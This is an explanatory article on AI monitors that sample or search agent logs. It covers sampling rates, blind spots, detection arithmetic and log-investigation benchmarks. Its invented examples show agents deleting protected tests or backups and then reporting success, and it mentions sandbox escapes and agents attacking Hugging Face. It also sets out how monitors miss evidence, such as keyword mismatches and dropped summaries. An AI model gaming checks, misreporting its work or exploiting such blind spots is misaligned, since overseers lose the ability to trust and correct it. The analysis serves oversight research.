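# AI monitors that cannot read everything and must choose which logs to read

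## Why an AI monitor has to choose what it reads

An AI monitor is an AI model that examines records of another AI model's actions and reports anything that looks wrong. Companies use monitors to watch AI models that write code, run experiments and operate computers with little supervision, because these models produce far more records than staff could check. There are now too many records for the monitors to read in full, too. A monitor can read some in full, read others in shortened form, or search the whole collection for what seems relevant, but it cannot report misconduct in a record it never reads.

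### Agents, trajectories and telemetry

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on software for reading logs of AI activity, distinguishes a model, which is a fixed set of network weights, from an agent, which is a model with tools that let it act in some environment. The tools might be a command line, a browser or an email account. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and hand them part of the job.

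The full record of one run is a trajectory, or transcript. It holds the messages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. Here are a few lines from an invented one:

```
time      run   step  event        detail
09:14:02  0417     1  prompt       Fix the payment code. Do not edit the tests.
09:14:40  0417     2  tool_call    run_tests payments
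09:15:31  0417     3  tool_result  2 failed, 48 passed
11:52:07  0417   388  tool_call    edit_file tests/test_refund.py
11:52:09  0417   389  tool_result  1 file changed, 14 lines removed
11:53:20  0417   390  tool_call    run_tests payments
11:54:12  0417   391  tool_result  48 passed
11:54:30  0417   392  message      The payment tests now pass.
```

The run took 392 steps, and none of these eight looks bad on its own. Agents routinely edit files, and the closing message is true. To see the problem, a reader has to compare step 1 with steps 388 and 389 and notice that the agent cut lines from a file it was told to leave alone, and that the number of tests fell from fifty to forty-eight.

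Software can send lines like these from every run in a company to a telemetry store, a searchable database that holds the logs of many runs and of the systems they interacted with. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code, lists a structured record for each prompt, model request, request error and tool result. Someone has to switch telemetry on before any records reach the store.

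*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how well models can spot agents that covertly pursue their own aims, defines a monitor as a model paired with a prompt describing what to look for. The monitor takes in a trajectory and returns a score for how suspicious it is. A trusted monitor runs on a model the developer has reason to trust, often a weaker model than the agent it watches.

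### How much there is to read

Transcript length is measured in tokens, word fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Some transcripts fit well within that limit. In one of the test sets in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the median transcript has twelve turns and about 4,500 tokens.

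Evaluations of the most capable agents now generate millions of tokens, sometimes billions, according to Pilditch and colleagues, who analyzed one such run in detail. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write the paper. It made 554 tool calls itself and deployed sub-agents 79 times. The run came to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work, so a monitor with only the main agent's transcript would have had about a tenth of the text. Even the main agent never had the whole run in its context window, because its history went through eight compactions, in which software replaces earlier text with a shorter version to free up room.

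People cannot read everything the monitor skips. A single trajectory of three million tokens is about 2.25 million words, which would take a person 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read at 250 words a minute. Logs take longer to read than prose, so the actual time would be longer.

### Three designs and what they cost

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 trajectories of 3 million tokens each, or 3 billion tokens in total, and a monitor with a context window of 1 million tokens. The overseer could have the monitor read every trajectory in full, have it read summaries of every trajectory, or put the records into a telemetry store and let the monitor search them.

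| Design | Tokens read for the first question | Tokens read for each later question | What escapes the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory whole | 3 billion | 3 billion | Connections between passages in separate windows |
| Summaries of every trajectory | 3 billion to write them, 1 million to read them | 1 million | Whatever the summaries leave out |
| Searches of a store | 0.5 million, or about 13 million with re-reading | About the same again | Every record that no search returns |

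Reading everything takes at least three windows per trajectory, or 3,000 readings in total. In practice it takes more, because the window must also hold the monitor's instructions and its answer. If those take up a tenth of the window, each trajectory needs four readings, or 4,000 in total. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, one pass costs $3,000. That is cheap for an inquiry into a serious breach, but a company whose agents produce a batch like this every hour would pay about $26 million a year, and would have to pay again for each new question.

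Even an overseer who can afford to have every log read must split the longest ones into windows, which can separate related steps. If the invented run were 3 million tokens long, step 1 would fall in the first window and step 388 in the last. A monitor reading the last window would see an edit to a test file but not the instruction against it. Repeating the user's instructions at the top of every window fixes this case, but only because somebody knew beforehand that instructions matter. Other related steps would remain separated if nobody anticipated the connection. Monitors may also read a full window less well than a short one. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

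Summaries reduce only later reading, because some model must first read all 3 billion tokens to write them, though that model can be cheaper than the monitor. If each summary stays under 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 of them roughly fill a single context window, and the monitor can compare runs with one another, which it could not do while reading them piece by piece. But 1,000 tokens is about 750 words for a run that would take a person 150 hours to read, and the summarizer has to choose those words before anyone has asked a question about the run. For run 0417, the summary "The agent worked on the payment code and the tests now pass" would be accurate but would leave out the deleted tests.

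A querying monitor sees only what its searches of the store return. If it runs fifty searches and each returns twenty records of 500 tokens, it reads 500,000 tokens, which is half a window and one six-thousandth of the store. An agent normally rereads its whole accumulated history at every step, so the fifty searches require it to process 12.75 million tokens in total. That is still less than half of one percent of the store's size.

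Monitoring costs can fall further. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) describes a prototype that watches software releases for faults. An agent writes a specification of what to watch, a fixed program runs it, and a model comes back in only when something triggers. This used far fewer tokens than letting an agent search freely, and gave cleaner signals. It also moves the decision about what to look for even earlier, to when the agent writes the specification.

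An overseer who uses a querying monitor gives up any guarantee that the monitor has read the whole record even once. In the invented run, a search for edits in the tests folder immediately finds step 388, but a search for failures finds only step 3, which is an ordinary event.

### Four jobs that need different searches

Which design makes sense depends on what the overseer is trying to find out, and "monitoring" covers at least four jobs.

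Checking a known rule is the easiest job to specify. The overseer writes the rule as a search and runs it over every log, for example to find each run in which the prompt forbids editing tests and a later tool call changes a test file. Some rules can be checked without a model. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an account of an agent that handles failures in the company's build and test systems, gives the example of paging an engineer when the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment. Other rules need a model to judge what happened. After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside evaluations, Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts of its own recent internal evaluations to look for sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in its isolated test environment to reach systems beyond it. Anthropic's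 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no escapes among the evaluations that ran inside the company's sandbox tooling, but several misconfigurations that models had used. Checking a rule requires searching every run, because any run left out may be the one with the breach.

Someone investigating a known incident starts from one fixed point and works outward, and can rightly ignore most of the stored logs. In the first case in Anthropic's account, roughly 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude traced the change to a feature flag, a switch for a piece of code, that someone had turned on that morning. For larger incidents, a coordinating agent sends sub-agents to search the metrics dashboards, log store, code repository and chat channels, then combines their findings. The first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. A wrong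 first guess can misdirect every later search. The agent's running file of lessons contains a warning about this, written after an engineer trusted a configuration file before checking the metrics: "query the data first, then theorize." An investigation grows quickly when many agents are involved in the incident, as in the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had been in contact with one another.

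Problems that nobody has named are harder to find because the monitor has no search term to start from. It needs either to read broadly or to have a good sense of what normal looks like. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to develop that sense. The company's engineers assigned separate instances of Claude to single components of its new version-control system, such as the cache or the queue of code changes waiting to merge. These instances, which the engineers call "superfans", have access to telemetry and logs and continually look for anything odd. The team reports that they catch subtle and novel faults, and that conventional alerts seem crude by comparison. The narrow assignments probably make this open-ended search practical at a company whose merged code changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. The superfans'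 success does not carry over directly to detecting misconduct by agents, because they monitor the health of software, and it is easier to recognize an odd reading on a chart than an odd motive.

The last job is estimating how common a problem is, and a targeted search can make that estimate misleading. If a monitor's searches find 30 runs with deleted tests among 1,000, the true share could be 3% or 20%, depending on how many the searches missed. A reliable estimate requires reading either every run or a representative sample. When Anthropic studied what people use Claude Code for, it had a model read and classify each session's transcript, then checked the labels against automatically recorded telemetry. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labeled as creating or modifying code. This check was possible because the telemetry independently recorded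 whether code had changed, but there is usually no such record for a category like "misled the user".

### Monitors of agents inside AI companies

AI companies run some of their most capable agents internally, often before release and with access to valuable systems. METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that such agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of them would keep working on their own without anyone knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so.

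The usual safeguard is offline monitoring, in which a monitor reviews transcripts after the agent has acted and passes suspicious ones to people. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report listed automatic offline monitoring of internal Claude Code use as a safeguard. Its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview gives the share of traffic that each monitor reads. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covers all such output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output with signs of tool use. A second monitor also reads the prompt, which in a long run includes the conversation leading up to that step. It reads 25% of the exchanges in which the common agents call a tool to act, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything, plus whatever the first monitor flags.

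At a given sampling rate, the second monitor is more likely to read part of a long run than part of a short one. If a run has twenty eligible exchanges and each is sampled independently, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 99.7% at a 25% rate and about 4% at a 0.2% rate. Anthropic accordingly says the second monitor covers a majority of prompts from the common agent software, even though it samples only one in four exchanges.

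Further filters remove common kinds of false alarm, a tool that builds summaries from other summaries highlights the most worrying actions, and researchers read around 50 trajectories a week. The pipeline therefore combines a broad first reading, sampling where volume is high, and summaries before human review. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post about the company's next report, the sampling rates had not changed by August, and roughly half of all tokens from agent software reached the second monitor at some point.

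At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Its coverage of evaluations had been less complete. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterward.

Outsiders know much less about monitoring at other companies. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI were known to have published anything about their monitoring. The brief's first recommendation is that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.

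## What a blind spot is, and what a clean report proves

When a monitor reports nothing wrong, either nothing was wrong or the monitor missed something. The more likely the monitor was to report misconduct if it had happened, the more a clean report should reassure an overseer.

A blind spot is a class of events that a monitoring system would systematically fail to report. For example, if a monitor searches for the word "delete" but the company's storage tool calls deletion "prune", the monitor will miss every pruned file, however often it runs. This differs from a random miss, which another run might catch. A monitor that reads a random quarter of an agent's actions will miss many of them, but a fresh sample may include some that the last one skipped. Blind spots can come from any part of the system, including the logging software, the searches, the summaries and the monitor's instructions,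 so a better model may not remove them.

### Five ways to miss a deleted backup

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a database server without touching the backups. The agent deletes the only current backup of the customer database, then reports that it has freed 240 gigabytes. A querying monitor later searches the company's logs for destructive actions.

A monitor that searches the logs for a deletion will find nothing if no log captured it. This can happen without tampering. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) killed and restarted the programs that relay log records in a test system. Lines written while a relay was down never reached the log, and the software dropped some batches of records after its retries ran out. Cryptographic links between log lines reveal later edits, but they don't reveal a line that was never written, because it leaves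 no gap in the chain. Other logs have too little detail. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that runs a script of many operations in one call. The agent put 86% of its 1,283 actions through the tool, and its activity log held one entry per script. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log can include an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry showing that the agent called the storage tool is little use if it omits which file the agent removed.

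Even a complete log entry helps only if the monitor retrieves it. A search for "delete" or "backup" would miss an entry that records the deletion of a backup only as `rm /srv/snap/customers-1130.tar`. A monitor can also miss whole categories of runs because nobody set it to read them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's monitors for model reasoning did not run on the evaluations in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

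If the search does return the run, the monitor may get only a summary: "Freed 240 GB on the database server by removing old files." The summary is true but doesn't mention the backup.

A monitor with the full text can still miss the deletion among hundreds of ordinary file operations, or notice it and misjudge it, for example by taking the file for an expired copy. People also misjudge things they notice. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the company did not yet understand what that implied.

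Radiology has a precedent for telling such failures apart. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for nodules in chest X-rays. Kundel and Nodine classified a miss as a search error if the radiologist never looked at the nodule, a recognition error if the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if the radiologist looked at it for longer. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

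An overseer can do something similar with a monitor. The monitor's search history shows whether its searches returned the deletion, and the text in its context window shows whether a summary kept it. It is harder to tell whether the monitor failed to notice the deletion or misjudged it, because the overseer has to rely on what the monitor wrote. When several things went wrong, it makes sense to start with the earliest, since better judgment cannot help if no log recorded the deletion. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) applies this rule to a related chain of five conditions that must hold before anyone can monitor a model through its written reasoning.

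### From five stages to one detection rate

The monitor reports the deletion only if all five stages succeed. The chance of that is a product of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

```
P(reported) = P(recorded)
            × P(retrieved | recorded)
            × P(kept in summary | retrieved)
            × P(noticed | kept in summary)
            × P(judged correctly | noticed)

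            = 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90  ≈  0.41
```

These rates are invented, and none of them looks alarming alone. Here is what they do to 1,000 deleted backups:

| Stage | Success rate | Deletions lost here | Deletions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log records it | 95% | 50 | 950 |
| A search returns it | 70% | 285 | 665 |
| The summary keeps it | 85% | 100 | 565 |
| The monitor notices it | 80% | 113 | 452 |
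| The monitor judges it correctly | 90% | 45 | 407 |

Nearly half of the 593 misses come from the search. A perfect search would raise detection to 58%, and perfect judgment would raise it to 45%.

Each rate has to describe the events that passed the earlier stages. An overseer who tests the stages separately and multiplies the results can get the wrong answer, because stages may fail on the same events. Suppose the search finds 80% of deletions and the summarizer, tested separately, also keeps 80%. If their failures are unrelated, 64% of deletions pass both stages. If they fail on exactly the same deletions, 80% pass, but fixing the search alone would recover none of the other 20%, because the summarizer would still drop them.

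One wrong assumption can produce this pattern. Suppose everyone who set up the monitoring assumed that an agent removes a backup by running a delete command. In one run, the agent instead shortens how long the server keeps backups, and the storage service deletes the file overnight. The log records the settings change 95% of the time, the same rate as for other actions. But the search is designed to find deletions, so it finds the change only 10% of the time. The summarizer classifies settings changes as housekeeping and keeps this one in 40% of cases. The monitor picks it out in 40% of those, then classifies it as harmless half the time. The chance of catching the change is therefore 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.50, or less than 1%. An overseer who knew only the 41% figure for ordinary deletions could not infer this.

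A second monitor helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Two monitors that each catch 41% of events would together catch 65% if they failed independently, but monitors built on language models are unlikely to do so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to benchmark questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so upgrading both monitors could improve each one but make the second less useful as a check on the first. If both monitors read the same incomplete log, neither can see what is missing from it, whatever models they use.

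### What a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule turns a detection rate into the value of a clean report. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a run contains misconduct, the monitor detects 41% of misconduct, and it never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such runs, 100 contain misconduct, and the monitor catches 41 of them and misses 59. All 900 harmless runs get a clean report. That makes 959 clean reports, 59 of them wrong:

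```
P(misconduct | clean report) = (0.10 × 0.59) / (0.10 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 1.00)
                             ≈ 0.06
```

The clean report lowers the probability of misconduct from 10% to about 6%. Getting it down to 1% would take a detection rate of about 91%, so each of the five stages would have to succeed about 98% of the time. For the backup lost through a settings change, a clean report lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.9%.

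Veterinary scientists use the same reasoning to decide whether a country's cattle are free of a disease. In a review of the methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that these scientists also usually assume there are no false alarms, because when a disease is rare, investigators follow up every positive test until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. An overseer can make the same assumption only if somebody checks the monitor's alerts with similar care. However, the assumption makes little difference to clean reports. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, the probability of misconduct after a clean report would be 6.5% instead of 6.2%. The effect on alerts would be much larger, since 45 of the 86 would be false.

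Veterinary surveillance also requires investigators to choose a "design prevalence", the level of infection they want to be able to rule out. They then calculate how likely their tests would have been to find nothing at that level. Suppose 10 runs in a batch of 1,000 contain a deleted backup, and the monitor misses each such deletion 59% of the time. If its misses are independent, the chance that it flags none of the ten is 0.59 to the tenth power, or about half of one percent. A clean report on the whole batch would therefore be strong evidence against ten ordinary deletions but weak evidence against a single one. If the agents had instead lost the ten backups through settings changes, the monitor would return a clean report about 93% of the time.

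A clean report is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the kind of misconduct it covers, how much of it would have to be present, and how often the monitor detects it. The overseer has to estimate that detection rate, for instance by having people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed over. How low the remaining probability should be depends on the harm. Meletis and colleagues describe weighting the chance of a missed infection by its consequences. By that standard, 6% might be fine for an edited test file and far too high for an agent that has escaped its sandbox.

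### When the records cannot settle the question

The monitor could in principle have avoided every miss described so far, but some questions can't be answered from the records at all. Suppose the user sometimes approves a deletion by phone and the log has no field for approvals. Approved and unapproved deletions then leave identical records. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

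*The Oversight Gap*, published in September 2026, gives a statistical version of this limit and measures how far real monitors fall below it. Its measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad records that a monitor blocks and the share of harmless records that it approves. Guessing scores 50%. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the records that harmless and bad behavior produce. TV is 0 when the two kinds of behavior produce the same records with the same frequencies, and 1 when they never produce the same record. The theorem holds for any monitor that reads one record at a time:

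```
balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV
```

If A is the set of records that the monitor approves, then the monitor approves harmless behavior with probability P₀(A) and blocks bad behavior with probability 1 − P₁(A). Its balanced accuracy is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. TV is defined as the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all sets of records, so balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2 × TV. When TV is 0, every monitor approves bad behavior at the same rate as harmless behavior. No monitor, however capable, can then beat chance, and a clean report leaves a 10% probability of misconduct at 10%.

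In the main experiment, a monitor must judge whether an AI assistant serving many customers answered one customer with another customer's data. The monitor sees a customer's request for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant's answer. Each of 40 such details has four interchangeable values. A random draw picks two, and a coin toss decides which belongs to the customer, so a leaked address looks just like a correct one and TV is 0. In other versions, some leaks are visible because the assistant gives the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type instead of an address.

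When every leak was visible in this way, a 20-line program scored 100%. Nine language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Much of the shortfall came from not checking whether the value was the right kind for the field. Adding an instruction to check this raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. The same instruction made no real difference when leaked and correct answers looked alike (50.3% before, 49.2% after). These models are old, and current ones might well spot a blood type in an address field without the instruction, but the 50% limit on identical records still applies to them.

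The paper then tests monitors under four conditions to see what would help when the record alone is not enough. The tests start with single exchanges, then move to 16-turn trajectories in which an agent calls tools and the personal detail appears midway. A "second run" repeats the same request after changing the other customer's data. If the answer changes, it depended on data it should not have used.

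| What the monitor had | Single exchange | 16-turn trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| The record, with instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| The record and a real second run | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| The record, a real second run and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% | 86.3% |

An imagined second run was useless. Its value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because the models tended to repeat the value they had already seen. A real second run helped only modestly until the monitor also had a rule for what to compare. The rule mattered even more on the longer trajectories.

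*The Oversight Gap* also varies the length of the trajectories from 2 to 64 turns. With the record alone, average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, as the theorem requires. With a second run and the comparison rule, average accuracy fell steadily with length, but the individual models did not follow that average. Five of the seven held steady or gained up to 9 points, while the other two lost up to 39, and their scores on short sessions did not predict the drop. An overseer would have to test the particular model at the lengths it will read.

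When monitors had the option to answer that they could not verify a case, they used it in only 12.6% of the cases where it was the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless answers. Two frontier models also missed a bias in the experiment itself. Each checked an early version and approved all 40 details, but a simple statistical test exposed a pattern. Of the 28 pairs whose values had a natural order, such as amounts, tiers or dates, 25 had the higher value as the leaked one. Correcting this bias overturned three of the paper's findings.

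The trajectories were synthetic and involved no real agent software, although records from a real flaw in an AI server gave similar results. The remedy also worked unevenly on a second problem, detecting whether a model's verdict shifts toward the user's stated opinion. There, the accuracy of monitors given a second run and a rule ranged from 50% to 100%. The exact accuracy figures may not carry over to other settings, but the theorem does not depend on them.

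### What a stronger model can repair

In the backup example, a model that noticed and judged everything perfectly would raise detection from 41% to 57%. If it also searched and summarized perfectly, detection would reach 95%, the maximum possible with those logs.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) draws a related distinction between two sources of error in monitors that read an agent's reasoning. "Elicitation error" is the error a monitor would make even if it knew exactly what the agent was going to output. A more capable monitor or more computing time can reduce it. An "information gap" arises when the monitor misreads the agent's reasoning. Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes this gap by construction, but an overseer who does not trust the agent has good reason to refuse, and such a monitor would probably share the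 agent's mistakes.

Neither remedy adds evidence that is missing from the logs. Comparing the server's files before and after the run would reveal the missing backup even if no log captured the deletion. Theodoro found such end-state records essential for estimating how many actions the logs had missed. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 test runs with these records, but in 10 without them. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records. End-state records also miss any action that the agent later undoes.

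Second runs have gaps too, because they reveal only the differences that someone thought to compare. In *The Oversight Gap*, monitors that compared just the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of harmless answers, because wording varies from run to run. A second run also can't show whether a user approved the deletion by phone, so the overseer has to ask the user.

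## Query selection: deciding what to search for

In the invented example of the deleted backups, the search lost more deletions than any other stage. The search tool can cause some of those losses, for instance if it ranks records by similarity and ranks the right one too low. But even when the tool works perfectly, a querying monitor can miss a record because none of its queries match it.

### One investigation, query by query

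A querying monitor works in a loop. It starts with a hypothesis about what happened, chooses a table, a time range and a filter that would reveal evidence of it, and reads the rows returned. Those rows usually contain an identifier, such as a file name, an account or a request number, which the monitor uses in its next query. The loop ends when the monitor decides it has an answer or runs out of budget.

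Take the version of the backup case in which the agent ran no delete command but shortened how long the server keeps backups. On December 1 an engineer notices that a customer backup is missing, and the overseer asks the monitor whether an agent was responsible. The monitor's first hypothesis is that somebody deleted the file:

```
QUERY 1   storage_events, Nov 30 to Dec 1
          action = "delete" AND path contains "customers"

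time             actor            path                          policy
Dec 01 02:00:11  cleanup-service  /srv/snap/customers-1130.tar  p-77

QUERY 2   config_changes, Nov 24 to Dec 1
          object = "p-77"

time             actor       change             request
Nov 30 16:42:05  svc-deploy  keep_days 30 -> 0  9f3c

QUERY 3   agent_events, Nov 30
          request = "9f3c"

time             run   step  event      detail
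Nov 30 16:42:04  0522   211  tool_call  run_script tidy.sh

QUERY 4   agent_events, all dates
          run = "0522" AND event in ("prompt", "message")

time             run   step  event    detail
Nov 30 14:05:30  0522     1  prompt   Free up space on db-04. Do not touch the backups.
Nov 30 17:10:48  0522   240  message  Cleanup on db-04 is finished.
```

Four queries lead from a missing file to run 0522, in which the agent did something its instructions prohibited. Each query after the first uses an identifier found by the previous one, so one bad query would keep the monitor from reaching that run.

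The monitor's first query could use the wrong column name or the wrong value. If it writes `operation` where the table has `action`, the database returns an error, and the monitor can look up the right column. A wrong value, such as "delete" where the service writes "prune", is more dangerous because the query runs normally and returns no rows, as it would if there were nothing to find.

The second query finds the settings change only if its time range goes back far enough. The change came more than nine hours before the deletion, so a monitor that searched only the preceding hour would find nothing and might conclude that nobody had changed the policy.

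Suppose the monitor then overlooks the request number and asks for everything `svc-deploy` did on November 30. Many agents share that account, and it made 4,000 calls spread evenly over the day. If the tool returns only the first 100 rows, they end at 00:36, and the call that matters is around row 2,780. To find it, the monitor needs some sign that there are more results and has to act on that sign.

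A monitor can also focus too narrowly on its first hypothesis. Query 1 shows that the storage service's own cleanup job removed the file. A monitor looking for an agent that ran a delete command could reasonably report a routine expiry. It would be right about what deleted the file, but it would not have investigated why a backup less than two days old had expired.

Deciding when to stop is difficult even after a query succeeds. Query 4 explains one missing backup, but the monitor has not checked whether `tidy.sh` changed anything else, or whether other runs shortened other policies. Searching for every cut to `keep_days` in the past month would take one more query. No row in the store marks the last relevant record, so in practice the monitor often stops when its budget runs out.

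### From guided questions to open-ended hunting

The best measurements of this loop come from computer security, where models search large log stores for the few records an intruder left. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected the company's logs in 57 database tables. They generated 7,542 questions and used 589 for testing. Each question gives the model one alert as background and asks for a detail connected with another alert, such as an account's security identifier. The model writes database queries and has up to 25 turns to answer. A right answer scores 1. A wrong answer that contains the last step before the solution scores 0.4, and earlier steps score less.

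In the 2025 test, GPT-4o averaged 0.293 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. Both models now have successors, so the scores are mostly out of date, but the findings about searching are probably less dated. The models had to work out the tables' columns for themselves, and across models the share of queries that succeeded correlated with the score at 0.86. Some of that correlation must reflect general ability, since a model that writes better queries usually reasons better too.

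Scores climbed steeply as the number of turns rose from 5 to 15, then leveled off. Starting over helped more. When the researchers let GPT-4o try a question up to three times and kept the best attempt, its score rose from 0.354 to 0.563. But they needed the correct answer to pick the best attempt, and a monitor wouldn't have it. The size of the gain suggests how much a monitor loses by not knowing that its investigation went wrong.

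Removing the alert tables lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.260 to 0.213. Giving it only the alert tables raised the score to 0.459, partly because the researchers had built the questions from those tables. An overseer looking for misconduct that set off no alert has no such tables to search and no ready-made question to guide the search.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) tested something closer to that situation. It gave five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no questions or hints, and told them to find the exact times of the malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging 3.8% of malicious events on average. No run found them all. To meet the researchers' minimum for unsupervised use, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 found half in 5 of 13 categories,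 and the other four models did so in none. No model passed in a wider run of 11 models either, as reported in Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Other models have since overtaken all five in the original comparison, so 3.8% is a poor guide to what a current monitor would find.

The most recent of the three tests uses newer models and gives them a little help. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) turns published reports of real intrusions into 56 synthetic scenarios, with 16.4 million log records in total. Less than 0.07% of the records belong to an attack. In the sparsest scenario, roughly 21 of about 409,500 records do (0.0051%). These records cover six attacker actions, which spanned 98 minutes of a 75-hour log. A random sample of 1,000 records from that log would have about a 5% chance of containing any of the attack records.

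The main comparison used ten other scenarios, which have between 109,000 and 231,000 records each. In each investigation, the model receives three unverified leads, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity. It first runs a supplied query for each lead, then chooses its own queries. It can filter by log source and time. When a response reaches its size limit, the tool indicates that more results remain and supplies a marker for fetching them. The model may write up to 50,000 tokens.

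An attacker's action counts as found if the model's queries returned enough records to prove it. Proof often takes more than one record. For example, a file-creation record may identify the creator only by a process number, and a second record links that number to a program. With every log available, the supplied queries alone found 16.4% of the provable actions. MiniMax-M3 found 59.0% by investigating further, and GPT-6-Astra found 80.3%.

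| Test | What the model starts with | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question and an alert | Correct answers, with partial credit | 0.606 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | The database alone | Malicious events flagged | 3.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| APTInvestBench | Three leads, two of them false | Provable actions with enough evidence retrieved | 80.3% (GPT-6-Astra) |

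The last two rows differ in starting point and in what they count, as well as in model, so the rise from 3.8% to 80.3% in five months is not a measure of progress. The ten APTInvestBench scenarios contain 1,473 malicious records and 76 attacker actions. If two well-chosen records were enough to prove each action, a model could prove all 76 with about a tenth of the malicious records. A monitor that flags 3.8% of events may therefore still detect that an attack took place, but its flags would show little about how far the attack went.

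*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of how much guidance helps, because it tested guided and unguided search together. It gave 23 models the disks of ten hacked servers, along with alerts from a security product. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed but struggled to search the disks for intrusions that had triggered no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any of the servers.

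In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) removed query selection from the task by giving five models log lines already chosen around an alert. The models' usual error was then to report harmless activity as an attack, rather than to miss a real one. Their trouble with unguided searching therefore does not seem to come from a general tendency to flag too little. A monitor might miss a malicious record because it never ran the right query, and then raise a false alarm about a harmless record that it did retrieve.

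### The same monitor on different logs

A monitor's searches also depend on which tables it has, even when it does not need the missing ones. In APTInvestBench, Wang and colleagues repeated the investigations without the separate network logs and looked only at actions that a model could prove with or without them. The share of these actions that the final reports supported with evidence fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions supported in the first set of reports were unsupported in the second, and newly supported actions offset most of this loss.

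In one of these runs, the agent searched for a web-access log that was no longer available and never retrieved the records it needed, although they were still in the store. A stricter comparison included only actions whose evidence was identical in both conditions. MiniMax-M3 retrieved enough evidence for 62.5% of these actions with every log and 40.6% without the network logs, but all five GPT models did better without the network logs. Adding or removing a table could leave the average detection rate unchanged while changing which actions the monitor misses.

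Models did not always report the evidence they found. Averaged over eleven models and seven logging conditions, their queries returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of provable actions, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. An overseer who reads only the report would miss an action that the monitor retrieved but left out, although the search history would still contain it.

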